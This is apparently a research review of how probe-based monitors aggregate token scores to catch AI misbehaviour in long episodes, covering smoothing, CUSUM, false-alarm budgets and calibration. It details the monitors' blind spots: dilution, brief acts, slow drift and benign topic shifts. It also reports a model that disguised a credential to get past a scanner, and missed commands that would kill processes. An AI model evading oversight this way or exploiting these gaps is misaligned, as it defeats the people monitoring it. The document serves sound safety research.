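An example episode has twelve token scores, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0. The 6 comes from a harmless token that scored high by accident, and the four 4s come from real misbehaviour. The first six tokens alone would be a benign episode, so a good rule gives them a low score and the whole series a high one. α is 0.5, the rolling window is four tokens, and the attention weights are 10 for the five high-scoring tokens and 1 for the rest.

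| Rule | First six tokens (benign) | Whole series (bad) | Whole series plus 1,000 tokens that score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.83 | 0.02 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Moving average, then maximum | 3 | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Attention weighting | 4 | 3.86 | 0.21 |

With the maximum, no threshold can catch the misbehaviour without also flagging the spike. Rolling means separate the two best, since any threshold between 1.5 and 4 works. But this depends on the misbehaviour lasting as long as the window. A single bad token with a score of 4 would give a rolling mean of 1, below the spike's 1.5.

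The extra 1,000 tokens dilute the mean and the attention-weighted score until both fall below their values for the benign opening. The other three scores don't change, but real tokens wouldn't all score exactly 0, and each additional one could spike.

Dilution gets worse as an episode goes on. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) finds that a running mean over a reasoning trace becomes smoother but less responsive as the trace lengthens, while scores from single tokens are too unstable to monitor. After 20,000 tokens that score 0, misbehaviour that scores 4 must last about 6,700 tokens to raise the running mean to 1. After 900,000 such tokens, it must last 300,000.

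A running mean can also cause false alarms while it covers only a few tokens. In examples from *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which used probes to detect calculation errors, the running score of an error-free answer could briefly exceed the threshold near the start and then settle below it. A monitor that acted on the first crossing would have flagged that answer.

How much an operator loses by averaging scores depends on how the bad behaviour is spread across the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared ways of combining scores from the steps of a run. The maximum was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets, and the mean of the three highest steps beat it significantly on 3 datasets. The maximum did better on agent tasks, where the single step at which the agent gave up dominated the run, than on arithmetic, where a wrong answer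 slightly disturbed several steps.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) looked for false statements in long answers and found that the maximum score outperformed the mean score by more as answers got longer. On one model, the gap was 8.1 points of AUROC with answers limited to 256 tokens and 12.1 points at 1,024, though the prompts and the share of wrong answers changed too. Both papers report AUROC, so neither shows how many false alarms a fixed threshold would give as episodes get longer.

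### How much smoothing helps against chance

Averaging a few neighbouring scores before taking the maximum greatly lowers the threshold a monitor needs, if the tokens' errors are independent. On the hypothetical service, with 20,000 Gaussian token scores per episode and a false-positive rate of 0.05% per episode, a single-token monitor needs a threshold 5.45 standard deviations above the benign average. The mean of 16 independent scores has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single score, so a monitor that averages 16-token windows can set its threshold 1.36 single-token standard deviations above the benign average, even if it counts every overlapping window as a separate test.

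Suppose the model misbehaves for 16 tokens whose scores average 2 standard deviations above the benign mean. The single-token monitor would catch this less than 0.5% of the time, while the windowed monitor would catch it more than 99% of the time.

Smoothing doesn't stop false alarms growing with length. With the threshold at 1.36, an episode of 200,000 tokens would still be about ten times as likely to raise a false alarm as one of 20,000, because it contains ten times as many windows. But smoothing does reduce how many detections are lost when the threshold is raised to compensate. Raising it to 1.46 brings the false-positive rate back to 0.05%, and the monitor still catches about 98% of those 16-token stretches.

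These figures assume that scores at neighbouring tokens are independent, which they rarely are. If every pair of scores within a window had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the window's mean would be 0.40 instead of 0.25. The threshold would rise to 2.15, and detection at 20,000 tokens would fall from over 99% to about 35%. With a correlation of 0.5, detection would be 0.3%, no better than without smoothing. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that some features stay active over long stretches of text, which is a reason to measure the benefit of smoothing on the probe's own scores.

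For independent scores, a moving average with parameter α reduces noise as much as a plain average of (2 − α)/α scores. That is 3 scores when α is 0.5 and 19 when α is 0.1.

### Google DeepMind's test on very long prompts

The best public evidence on length comes from the probes for cyberattack requests. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them on short prompts and a few conversations, and chose their thresholds without any long prompts. They tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The benign prompts combined an ordinary coding request with whole public codebases on a related subject. The attack prompts had a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last codebase.

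The last column of the table applies the formula for effective looks to their results. It gives the number of independent short prompts that would together have the same chance of a false alarm as one long prompt.

| Probe and rule | Benign short prompts flagged | Benign long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short prompts equivalent to one long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 0.5 |
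| Attention over the whole prompt | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 0 |
| Linear, moving average then maximum | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% | 14 |
| Attention within rolling windows, then maximum | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 1.8 |
| 20 maxima added together | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% | 150 |

The mean and the moving average used the same kind of linear probe, trained in the same way, so their results differ mainly because of how they combine scores. The mean had few false alarms on long prompts but missed nearly all the attacks. The moving average, with very light smoothing (α = 0.5), caught nearly all of them but flagged long benign prompts 13 times as often as short ones.

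Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe for further tests. It computes an attention-weighted average in every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. This doesn't guarantee any smoothing, because the weights can concentrate on one token. In the twelve-score example, giving the spike a weight of 10 would raise the average for its four-token window from 1.5 to about 4.6. The low rate on long prompts therefore also depends on what the probe learned, including a small neural network that transforms each activation before the weighting.

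The last probe in the table has 20 "heads", each with its own learned way of scoring tokens. The probe adds up each head's highest score. On a very long prompt, every head has a good chance of giving some token a high score, which may explain why the probe flagged 82% of the very long benign prompts.

Kramár and colleagues also tried two rules with probes trained on rolling windows. With 20 heads, the rolling-window rule flagged 1.0% of benign long prompts and missed 5.19% of long attacks, while taking each head's maximum flagged 6.53% and missed none. The researchers' original error weights favoured stricter thresholds. Under those weights, the maximum rule flagged 0.21% of benign short prompts and 19.33% of long ones, compared with 0.4% and 6.53% under the final weights. The researchers probably also kept a different one of their 100 trained copies under each set of weights. An operator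 couldn't have predicted the rate on long prompts from the rate on short ones.

The selected type of probe had a steadier false-positive rate across prompt lengths. Under the original weights, it flagged 0.21% of short benign prompts and 0.37% of long ones, but it missed 9.96% of long attacks instead of 3.03%.

The test had only 812 long benign prompts, so 1.23% is 10 false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 2.3%. If long prompts had the same rate as short ones, we would expect about six false alarms, and chance could explain the difference. The result is good evidence that this probe avoids the sharp rise in false alarms seen with simpler maximum rules, but the sample is too small to show whether its false-positive rate is completely flat. On a service with 10 million such prompts a day, 1.23% would mean 123,000 false alarms a day, so the probe would still need a cascade.

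Training the probe on long prompts is an alternative to finding a better rule for combining scores. An attention probe trained this way flagged 1.17% of benign long prompts and missed 1.34% of long attacks, compared with 87.88% when trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts took 22 times as much compute.

### Anthropic's smoothing and weighted loss

During training, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic replace each token's score with the mean of the last 16 scores, so that one odd token is less likely to flag a whole exchange. In deployment they use an exponential moving average, because it requires storing only one number instead of 16.

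Changing the rule for combining scores after training can make a probe perform worse. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took probes trained on the last token of a text and used the maximum score over all tokens instead. AUROC fell in all six cases, by up to 0.10 for judging truthfulness. Anthropic's change is much smaller, since the old and new rules both average recent scores.

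The training loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. When two exchanges share a harmless opening but have opposite labels, an ordinary loss pushes the probability for the opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the errors:

loss = w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ, where wₜ = exp(sₜ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ))

Here sₜ is the smoothed score at token t, eₜ is the usual classification error there, and τ, which the paper sets to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on high scores. In a harmful exchange, a token with a score of −4 gets about 0.03% as much weight as one with a score of 4, so the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no effect on the loss.

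In a harmless exchange, the same weights increase the penalty for an isolated high score. Suppose 1,000 smoothed scores are −4 and one is 4. A plain average of the errors would be 0.022, but the weighted loss is about 3.0, or 136 times as large. Training therefore strongly discourages even a single confident mistake, which makes sense for a system in which one flag cuts off the rest of the output.

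Cunningham and colleagues tested smoothing and weighting, separately and together, on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get weapons information. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public chatbot dataset. Compared with a probe that used neither, smoothing or weighting alone reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. Windows of around 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or much longer ones.

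The ablation shows that the probe misses fewer attacks at the same false-positive rate. It doesn't test whether that rate stays the same as exchanges get longer, and the researchers cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens.

### Looking for evidence in several windows

A 16-token average may still respond too strongly to a few alarming words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes to look for more widely spread evidence. Their training score for an exchange is the average of its eight highest 16-token windows:

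exchange score = (s₍₁₎ + s₍₂₎ + … + s₍₈₎) / 8

where s₍₁₎ is the highest window mean, s₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on. They also penalise variation among the window scores of benign exchanges, with more weight on the high ones. Applying this penalty to harmful exchanges as well made the results worse, because real evidence can be scattered.

The eight highest windows can all contain the same spike, because the windows overlap and one high token raises 16 of them. Eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens, so the formula doesn't require evidence in eight separate places. The method may therefore help mainly by changing what the probe learns, especially since it uses a moving average at run time, as Anthropic's does.

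He and colleagues report that their method improved the detection rate by 35.55% relative to strong streaming baselines, at a false-positive rate of 1%. They also use a version of AUROC that covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to strict thresholds. On biology tests with a Llama model, Anthropic's training method scored 65.35%, averaging the top eight windows scored 78.83%, and adding the penalty brought this to 82.15%. On chemistry tests, the same steps gave 78.93%, 80.96% and 81.68%. The total gain on chemistry was about as large as the variation between training runs.

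Averaging eight windows worked better than averaging four or sixteen. Of the α values tested at run time, 0.1 worked best, and results got steadily worse at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. This is further reason to suspect that the moving average in Google DeepMind's test smoothed too little, although that test used different probes and data.

The biology and chemistry exchanges averaged only about 3,000 tokens. On a broader set of high-stakes conversations, averaging about 300 tokens, the method did only slightly better than Anthropic's method and didn't beat the strongest alternative.

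### Why benign resemblance remains

Smoothing can remove most chance fluctuations, but not a high score with a lasting cause. A single alarming word in a harmless sentence is an intermediate case. Averaging dilutes the word's high score if the surrounding tokens score low, but the word may also raise the scores of later tokens, since the model's activations for those tokens depend on the earlier text.

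He and colleagues tested this with 448 harmless prompts that contained words associated with biological weapons, including a question about whether "Neo-Ebola" was too obvious a name for a disease in a novel. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests. The new method reduced the problem, beating Anthropic's by 1.5 to 2.7 points of AUROC, but most of the probes still flagged questions about how to win a computer game in which the player spreads a plague.

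Longer benign discussions are even harder to handle. He et al. acknowledge that expert conversations full of technical terms can produce sustained, consistent scores that look like real planning. Requiring more evidence before raising an alarm doesn't help when these scores continue throughout a harmless conversation.

The Gemini results show that taking a maximum can produce many false positives on such material. Kramár and colleagues tested benign cybersecurity conversations that seemed to lead up to an attack but never did. The linear probe flagged 8.2% of them with the mean and 75.41% with the moving average. The selected probe flagged 11.48%. The set probably had only 61 conversations, since all the published percentages are multiples of 1/61, but the difference between 8.2% and 75.41% is too large to be due to chance.

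On the hypothetical service, chance fluctuations caused about 30,000 of the 41,000 daily false alarms at 200,000 tokens per episode. If the errors were independent, averaging scores over 16 tokens with the threshold unchanged could remove nearly all of these. It would remove few of the 10,000 caused by short lookalike passages, if those passages typically lasted longer than 16 tokens, and almost none of the 1,000 caused by lookalike subjects. About 11,000 false alarms a day would remain, more than twice the budget of 5,000. Lowering the threshold to catch more misbehaviour would then cause more false alarms from lookalikes.

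Attention weighting could in principle reduce the remaining false alarms by learning to give little weight to harmless lookalikes. It needs training examples that distinguish these lookalikes from what the monitor should flag, and the Gemini results suggest that those examples may also need to be long.

### A test that would settle the question

Google DeepMind's experiment compared short prompts with nearly the longest possible ones, and the added code changed the content as well as the length. A more informative test would set thresholds so that every rule has the same false-positive rate at the shortest length. It would then keep the probes, rules and thresholds fixed and measure that rate on benign episodes of many lengths, such as 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million tokens.

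If F(n) is the share of benign episodes of n tokens that raise at least one alarm, the useful quantity is

H(n) = −ln(1 − F(n))

If each extra token adds an equal and independent chance of a false alarm, H(n) grows in proportion to n. If H(n) stays flat, extra length adds no false alarms. Growth between these two extremes would show how much the alarms cluster or how much the combining rule dilutes them.

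Researchers could separate the effect of length from that of subject matter by cutting real long episodes off at several points. They could then reword the passages that caused false alarms, keeping the meaning the same. A high score that disappeared after rewording was probably a chance fluctuation, while one that remained would suggest that the passage's harmless content resembles what the monitor is meant to detect.

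The test would also need episodes that contain misbehaviour, since a monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-positive rate that doesn't grow with length. Researchers could insert the same misbehaviour, lasting 10, 100 or 1,000 tokens, at different points in an episode and measure how often each rule catches it. If detection falls later in the episode, a rule with a shorter memory or a cumulative-sum detector may do better.

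Testing whether false alarms grow with length would require far more than 812 benign episodes. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, even 40,000 episodes of each length would produce only about 20 false alarms per length, enough to detect a tenfold increase but not a small one. At 1 million tokens each, 40,000 episodes contain 40 billion tokens, which may be why published tests at that length have been much smaller.

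## Can misalignment that begins late be caught without more false alarms?

The benign tokens that come before late misbehaviour make it harder to catch. Suppose an episode runs to 200,000 tokens and the model starts to misbehave at token 180,000. A monitor that raises an alarm at any high score has by then used 90% of its false-positive budget on benign tokens. If the first alarm stops the episode, a false one may end it before the misbehaviour starts. Averaging scores over the whole episode dilutes the signal from the bad tokens. In a sequential test that multiplies its evidence from the first token, the total will have fallen far below its starting value by the time the misbehaviour begins.

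Few tests include misalignment that begins late. De Negri and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of detection timing lacked either a label for the token where the failure begins or a threshold set in advance at the operator's intended error rate.

### Evidence that models go wrong late in long runs

The most direct evidence from real use is OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model. Earlier models gave up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. Besides the run that ended in a public upload, OpenAI describes one in which the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and wrote in its comments and reasoning that this was to get past the scanner.

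It's less clear that the model's aims changed late. In the run with the upload, the benchmark's instructions conflicted with the user's from the start, and the model needed an hour to find a way to follow the benchmark's. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, which is better evidence of a change during an episode. Training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer.

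OpenAI built its new monitor to review whole trajectories because a sequence of steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. To test it, the company re-ran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. But OpenAI doesn't report counts or a false-alarm rate, and the model may not have misbehaved in the same way the second time.

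One cause of late failures is the software around the model. When a run gets too long for the model's context window, many agent systems replace the older text with a summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that this can silently delete the operator's earlier safety rules. Rules specific to one deployment are the most vulnerable, while the general norms that benchmarks usually test tend to survive. Keeping the rules outside the summary is an easy fix, but it only works for rules that the system can quote. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studies a similar failure, in which an agent stops following a safety rule from an earlier turn but still completes its task, so checking whether the task succeeded wouldn't reveal the failure.

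Other late failures have no obvious trigger. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test in which models manage a simulated vending-machine business, in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered, and the collapses had no clear link to the context window filling up.

Some changes come early instead. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied each of 57 real coding sessions at several points and asked the copies unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. They compared 23 models on one session, and 17 gave noticeably less assistant-like answers than after filler text of the same length. The change often appeared by the first point measured and didn't build up steadily. Naming a favourite programming language isn't misalignment, but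 a detector that learns what is normal from the start of each episode could mistake an early change like this for normal behaviour.

### A running sum that resets at zero

Statisticians have worked since the 1950s on streams of measurements that behave normally and then change at an unknown moment. Their standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ))), starting from S₀ = 0

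Here xₜ is the probe's score at step t, and p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of that score during benign and bad behaviour. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Without the reset at zero, this would be a sequential test that adds the logarithms of its factors instead of multiplying the factors. The reset keeps a long benign stretch from pushing S far below zero, which would delay a later alarm.

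In the earlier example, a step's score is high with probability 10% in benign behaviour and 40% in bad behaviour. A high score adds ln 4, or 1.39, and a low score subtracts 0.41. The threshold is 3, and the bad behaviour starts at step 8.

| Step | Behaviour | Score | CUSUM | Sum without the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign | Low | 0 | −0.41 |
| 2 | Benign | Low | 0 | −0.81 |
| 3 | Benign | High | 1.39 | 0.58 |
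| 4 | Benign | Low | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 5 | Benign | Low | 0.58 | −0.24 |
| 6 | Benign | Low | 0.17 | −0.64 |
| 7 | Benign | Low | 0 | −1.05 |
| 8 | Bad | High | 1.39 | 0.34 |
| 9 | Bad | Low | 0.98 | −0.07 |
| 10 | Bad | High | 2.37 | 1.32 |
| 11 | Bad | High | 3.75 | 2.71 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm at step 11, while the plain sum is still below the threshold. If the benign stretch lasted a thousand steps instead, the plain sum would fall to about −226, and it would take roughly 730 bad steps to bring it back to zero. The CUSUM would reach the threshold after about ten bad steps.

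Because of the reset, a CUSUM that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas a sequential test can limit the chance of ever raising one, however long the episode. A CUSUM is therefore judged by the mean time between false alarms and the detection delay, which is the time from the change to the alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods which control the false-alarm rate instead of the mean time often have longer delays. An operator can still certify a CUSUM for episodes of a given kind by calibrating on its highest value in each episode, as with any other score.

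### What a tighter budget costs in delay

A short formula links the two measures. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives it as

delay ≈ ln(mean tokens between false alarms) / information per token

If p₀ and p₁ are correct and the scores are independent, the mean time between false alarms grows roughly as e^h, so the threshold h is roughly the natural logarithm of that time. Each bad token adds, on average, the information per token to the sum, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The delay is the threshold divided by the information per token.

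On the hypothetical service, with 20,000 tokens per episode, a false-positive rate of 0.05% per episode means one false alarm per 40 million tokens. If the misbehaviour gives 0.05 nats of evidence per token and scores are Gaussian, it shifts the mean score by 0.32 standard deviations. A monitor that raises an alarm when any single token scores above 5.45 standard deviations would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of catching the misbehaviour within 350 tokens. A CUSUM would catch it after about 350 tokens, since ln(40 million) is 17.5 and dividing by 0.05 gives 350.

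| False alarms per day | Tokens between false alarms | Delay at 0.5 nats per token | Delay at 0.05 nats | Delay at 0.005 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40 million | 35 | 350 | 3,500 |
| 500 | 400 million | 40 | 396 | 3,960 |
| 8 | 25 billion | 48 | 479 | 4,790 |

Cutting false alarms from 5,000 a day to 8 adds only about 129 tokens of detection delay when the evidence averages 0.05 nats per token. The same cut reduced the detection rate for a single misbehaving token from 33% to 7%.

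At a fixed threshold, a CUSUM has a roughly constant false-alarm rate per token, so longer episodes still produce more false alarms. But if episodes become ten times as long, raising the threshold enough to keep the rate per episode the same delays detection by only 46 more tokens when misalignment adds an average of 0.05 nats of evidence per token.

These small costs depend on the misbehaviour lasting longer than the delay, and on developers knowing what it does to the scores, because the formula needs p₁. If they expect a shift of m standard deviations and the real shift is s, each token adds on average

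m × s − m²/2

If the expected shift is 0.32 but the real shift is 0.2, each token adds about 0.013 nats to the sum instead of 0.05, and the detection delay rises from 350 tokens to about 1,320. If the real shift is below 0.16, half the expected shift, the sum tends to fall back to zero and the misbehaviour may never set off an alarm.

### Tests on hallucinations, conversations and loops

Itkin tested CUSUM on hallucinations, statements that a model makes up. The data were 2,700 answers with human labels for each token, and 943 contained at least one hallucination. The signal was 33 measurements per token, including text statistics, the model's token probabilities, and scores for whether one statement follows from another. None of the measurements were activations.

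With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the measurements should in theory allow a detection delay of about 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM on the output of a trained neural network caught only 24% of hallucinations, and took 11.5 tokens to detect those. The budget was also extremely loose, since one false alarm per 100 tokens would mean 200 in every episode on the hypothetical service.

Itkin attributes most of the gap to the score. The measurements carry about 3.5 nats per token, but the network's score captured only 0.78. Adding a measurement that carried extra information didn't improve detection. Compared with a simple linear score, a better score for each token cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, while adding up the evidence cut it by 4.5. This suggests that better training would help a probe more than a better alarm rule would.

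The hallucinations were also short, averaging about 11 tokens. At the service's budget of one false alarm per 40 million tokens, 0.78 nats per token implies a detection delay of about 22 tokens, and only about 12% of the hallucinations would last that long.

In this test, the CUSUM caught more hallucinations at the stricter threshold. It caught 32% with one false alarm per 200 tokens, compared with 19% with one per 50. This is probably because many false alarms at the looser threshold went off before the hallucination began.

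The formula also assumes that successive scores are independent, but Itkin's were strongly correlated over about 22 tokens. Under standard theory, this should multiply the delay by 22, to about 126 tokens. The real delay was much shorter because the detector usually fired before the correlation had time to matter. A delay of 350 tokens would give it time to matter, so if a probe's scores were equally correlated, the true delay could be as long as 7,700 tokens.

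Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, looked for gradual failure in 100-turn conversations. The models had to track something that changed every turn, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. With the full conversation in view, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, even when the questions got no harder. The decline began at the first turn, so a detector had no healthy period to learn from. When detectors monitored accuracy, most settings had no threshold that met the 5% false-alarm target.

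Şenol then removed this early decline by giving the models a correct summary of the current state at each turn. In some conversations, Şenol also made the questions harder partway through. The detectors had to flag this change within 33 turns, using rules developed on one model and applied unchanged to two others.

| Signal and rule | Changed conversations caught, Llama-3 70B | Changed conversations caught, Gemma 3 12B | Alarms on stable conversations, Llama-3 70B | Alarms on stable conversations, Gemma 3 12B |
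|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with CUSUM | 6 of 18 | 1 of 18 | not given | not given |
| Logical coherence, with a simple threshold | 11 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

Neither signal measures misalignment. Accuracy requires the correct answers, which an operator wouldn't have, and coherence only means that consecutive reasoning steps don't contradict each other. The CUSUM failed partly because of a design flaw. It couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, and some changes came at turn 34. A later version without this delay caught 14 of the 18 changes with Llama-3 70B. But it raised alarms on 3 of 12 stable conversations, though it had raised none on the model used to set its threshold.

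Some of Şenol's signals moved in an unexpected direction. As one model's accuracy collapsed, its repeated answers to the same question became slightly more alike, so a monitor designed to detect divergence would not have raised an alarm. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a simpler example of a badly chosen signal. On synthetic data, a monitor based on token probabilities raised an alarm on 63% of healthy streams and caught only 42% of streams in which the model was confidently repeating itself.

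A conversation of 100 turns gives only 100 measurements, while a probe gives one for every token. With so few measurements, the detectors in Şenol's simulations reached 80% detection on a single conversation only when accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. Pooling six conversations lowered this to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10. Pooling helps when many copies of a model change together, as they might if misalignment spread through a deployment, but not when one agent goes wrong alone.

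De Negri and colleagues' test on repetitive loops is closer to the problem, because it used probes on activations and labelled the token where each loop began. The loops also persisted until the model ran out of tokens. With a 5% false-alarm budget and a plain threshold, probes on the unmodified models caught at least 99% of the loops. Among those caught, the first alarm came before the loop began in 66% of cases for the open model Apertus and 59% for Llama, but only 26% for Mistral. On new kinds of prompts, this share fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral, though the probes still caught almost every loop. However, the probes flagged more tokens in healthy responses the longer those responses ran. If probes for misalignment did the same, long benign episodes would use up more of the budget than their length alone implies.

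Monitors have done better at catching misalignment that begins during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked models that became misaligned as developers trained them further. In 24 training runs, both the misalignment and the monitor's estimate of it crossed the danger level. The alarm came at the same checkpoint as the misalignment in 16 of those runs, earlier in 4 and later in 4. The false-positive rate was 2%. However, a developer can examine each checkpoint at length, which isn't possible for each token of a live episode.

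### Brief acts, slow drift and changes of topic

A brief act may end before a CUSUM accumulates enough evidence to raise an alarm. At the service's false-positive budget, an alarm requires 17.5 nats, so an act of 50 tokens must provide 0.35 nats per token, seven times as much as in the main example. Two of the three missed incidents that OpenAI describes each consisted of a single command, one of which would have killed every process the model had permission to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain why its monitor missed them.

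Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, show that a CUSUM can miss almost all short changes. They studied classifiers that keep learning from a stream of data, not language models. When the data change, the classifier's error rate jumps, then falls as the classifier adapts. With a strict threshold, a CUSUM on the errors detected fewer than 1% of the changes, whatever their size. With a threshold half as high, it missed 8% of jumps of about 33 percentage points but 96% of jumps of 50 points, because the classifier recovered faster from the larger ones. A very low threshold caught most changes but raised too many false alarms once the data were noisy.

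Short episodes cause the same difficulty. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed recorded runs of tool-using agents through a sequential detector. The detector had raised no alarm by the end of 17 of the 48 four-task runs and 33 of the 50 eight-task runs. The paper concludes that over short horizons, operators also need to limit what an agent can access.

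An operator can cover brief acts by running several CUSUMs side by side, some tuned to strong, short signals and others to weak, lasting ones. Dividing the false-positive budget equally among ten CUSUMs raises each threshold by ln 10, which adds 46 tokens of delay at 0.05 nats per token. Tuning the ten to different kinds of known misbehaviour would add the same delay. The method remains weak against misbehaviour that resembles none of the kinds it is tuned to detect.

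A CUSUM has enough time to catch slow drift, but evidence starts to build up later. Suppose the shift grows steadily from zero to 0.32 standard deviations over 10,000 tokens. The sum gains nothing on average until the shift reaches half its final size, and the alarm comes about 6,900 tokens after the drift began. An operator who kept updating the benign average to follow harmless changes might never get an alarm, because the drift would become part of the average.

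Benign changes of topic are the hardest case for the false-positive budget because they can last as long as real misbehaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured a direction in a model's activations that separates its usual assistant character from other characters. Over simulated conversations with Qwen 3 32B, the activations barely moved along this direction when the subject was coding or writing, but moved a long way when the user discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI, even though nobody was trying to manipulate the model.

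Suppose a harmless subject raises a probe's scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and 1% of the service's episodes spend 10,000 tokens on it. If a monitor looks for a single token above 5.45 standard deviations, its false-positive rate on those episodes would rise only from 0.05% to about 0.10%, or 100 false alarms a day. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.32 standard deviations would typically raise an alarm after 1,320 tokens, producing nearly 100,000 false alarms a day. To avoid most of them, the operator would have to raise the CUSUM's threshold from 17.5 to more than 130, which would increase the delay in detecting real misbehaviour from 350 tokens to at least 2,600.

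A better solution is to judge each score against what is normal for its context. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in how each observation depends on the earlier ones, instead of a change in the observations overall. If higher scores were normal in conversations about grief, the monitor wouldn't count them as evidence of misalignment. Developers would need to learn the normal scores for many subjects, and the monitor could still fail on a subject they hadn't covered.

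### Runs with a known moment of change

To test whether probes can detect late misalignment, researchers need long runs in which they know when the behaviour changed. They could make these by imitating the loss of rules during summarising. They would copy an agent's run just before the summary, delete a safety rule from one copy and keep it in the other, then let both continue with the same task and label the first action that broke the rule. Because the copies share their history and subject, a difference in probe scores would be hard to attribute to the topic. Some runs should contain one brief violation and others a lasting change, and the benign set should include many natural changes of topic.

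The results should give the detection delay over all the bad runs, including those the monitor missed. The time between false alarms also has to be measured carefully, as *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (Miyagawa and Ebihara, 2026) explains. The usual estimate averages the time to an alarm over the runs that had one and ignores the rest. If 10,000 benign episodes of 20,000 tokens produced five false alarms, each about halfway through, that estimate would be about 10,000 tokens. Dividing all the tokens by the number of alarms gives 40 million. Miyagawa and Ebihara use a method from medical survival studies. For a run without an alarm, it counts the time to an alarm as at least the run's length, but it can't estimate times beyond the longest run without extrapolating. For a strict budget, it would therefore be more reliable to report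 the share of episodes with a false alarm, separately for each episode length.

Benign data would be easy to get. A 0.05% limit requires 5,990 episodes. At 200,000 tokens each, they would contain about 1.2 billion tokens, which the hypothetical service processes in under ten minutes. But researchers lack runs in which a model went wrong without anyone deleting a rule. OpenAI's incidents are of that kind, but the company has published only a handful, without the activations.

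## Does a threshold set in testing hold up in deployment?

Under any alarm rule, the operator sets the threshold on test data and then relies on it in unlabelled deployment traffic. This can go wrong in three ways. The test data may contain too few benign episodes to set a threshold at the intended false-positive rate. The scores of bad and benign episodes may overlap so much that any threshold strict enough for the budget misses most of the misbehaviour. The deployment may also differ from the test data because the users, the tasks or the model have changed. Collecting more test episodes from the same source fixes only the first problem.

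### An audit of four monitors

Gao looked for all three problems in four settings. Each had monitors trained on visible text, on activations, and on the two together. Their thresholds came from separate benign units, with 95% confidence, and stayed unchanged for the test. These are the results for the combined monitors:

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Benign units for calibration | Detection at 5% target | Actual false-positive rate | Detection at 10% target | Actual false-positive rate |
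|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 69 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| A Llama model will refuse | 0.935 | 372 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| An agent will obey planted instructions | 0.80 | 100 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20.0% |
| A web agent will fail its task | 0.87 | 23 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

For high-stakes requests and refusals, false alarms stayed within the limits, but detection fell short of the 80% that Gao required. Limited calibration data explains part of the shortfall. With an uncertified threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate, an activation monitor for refusals detected 81% of them, but its actual false-positive rate was 11.4%. With an uncertified threshold set for 5%, it detected only 75%, so the main obstacle there was the overlap between the scores of positive and negative examples.

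Adding activations to the text monitor helped most when the false-positive budget was tight. At the 5% target, it raised detection from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals. At 10%, the gains were only about 8 and 4 percentage points. The text monitor for high-stakes requests used simple word statistics, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

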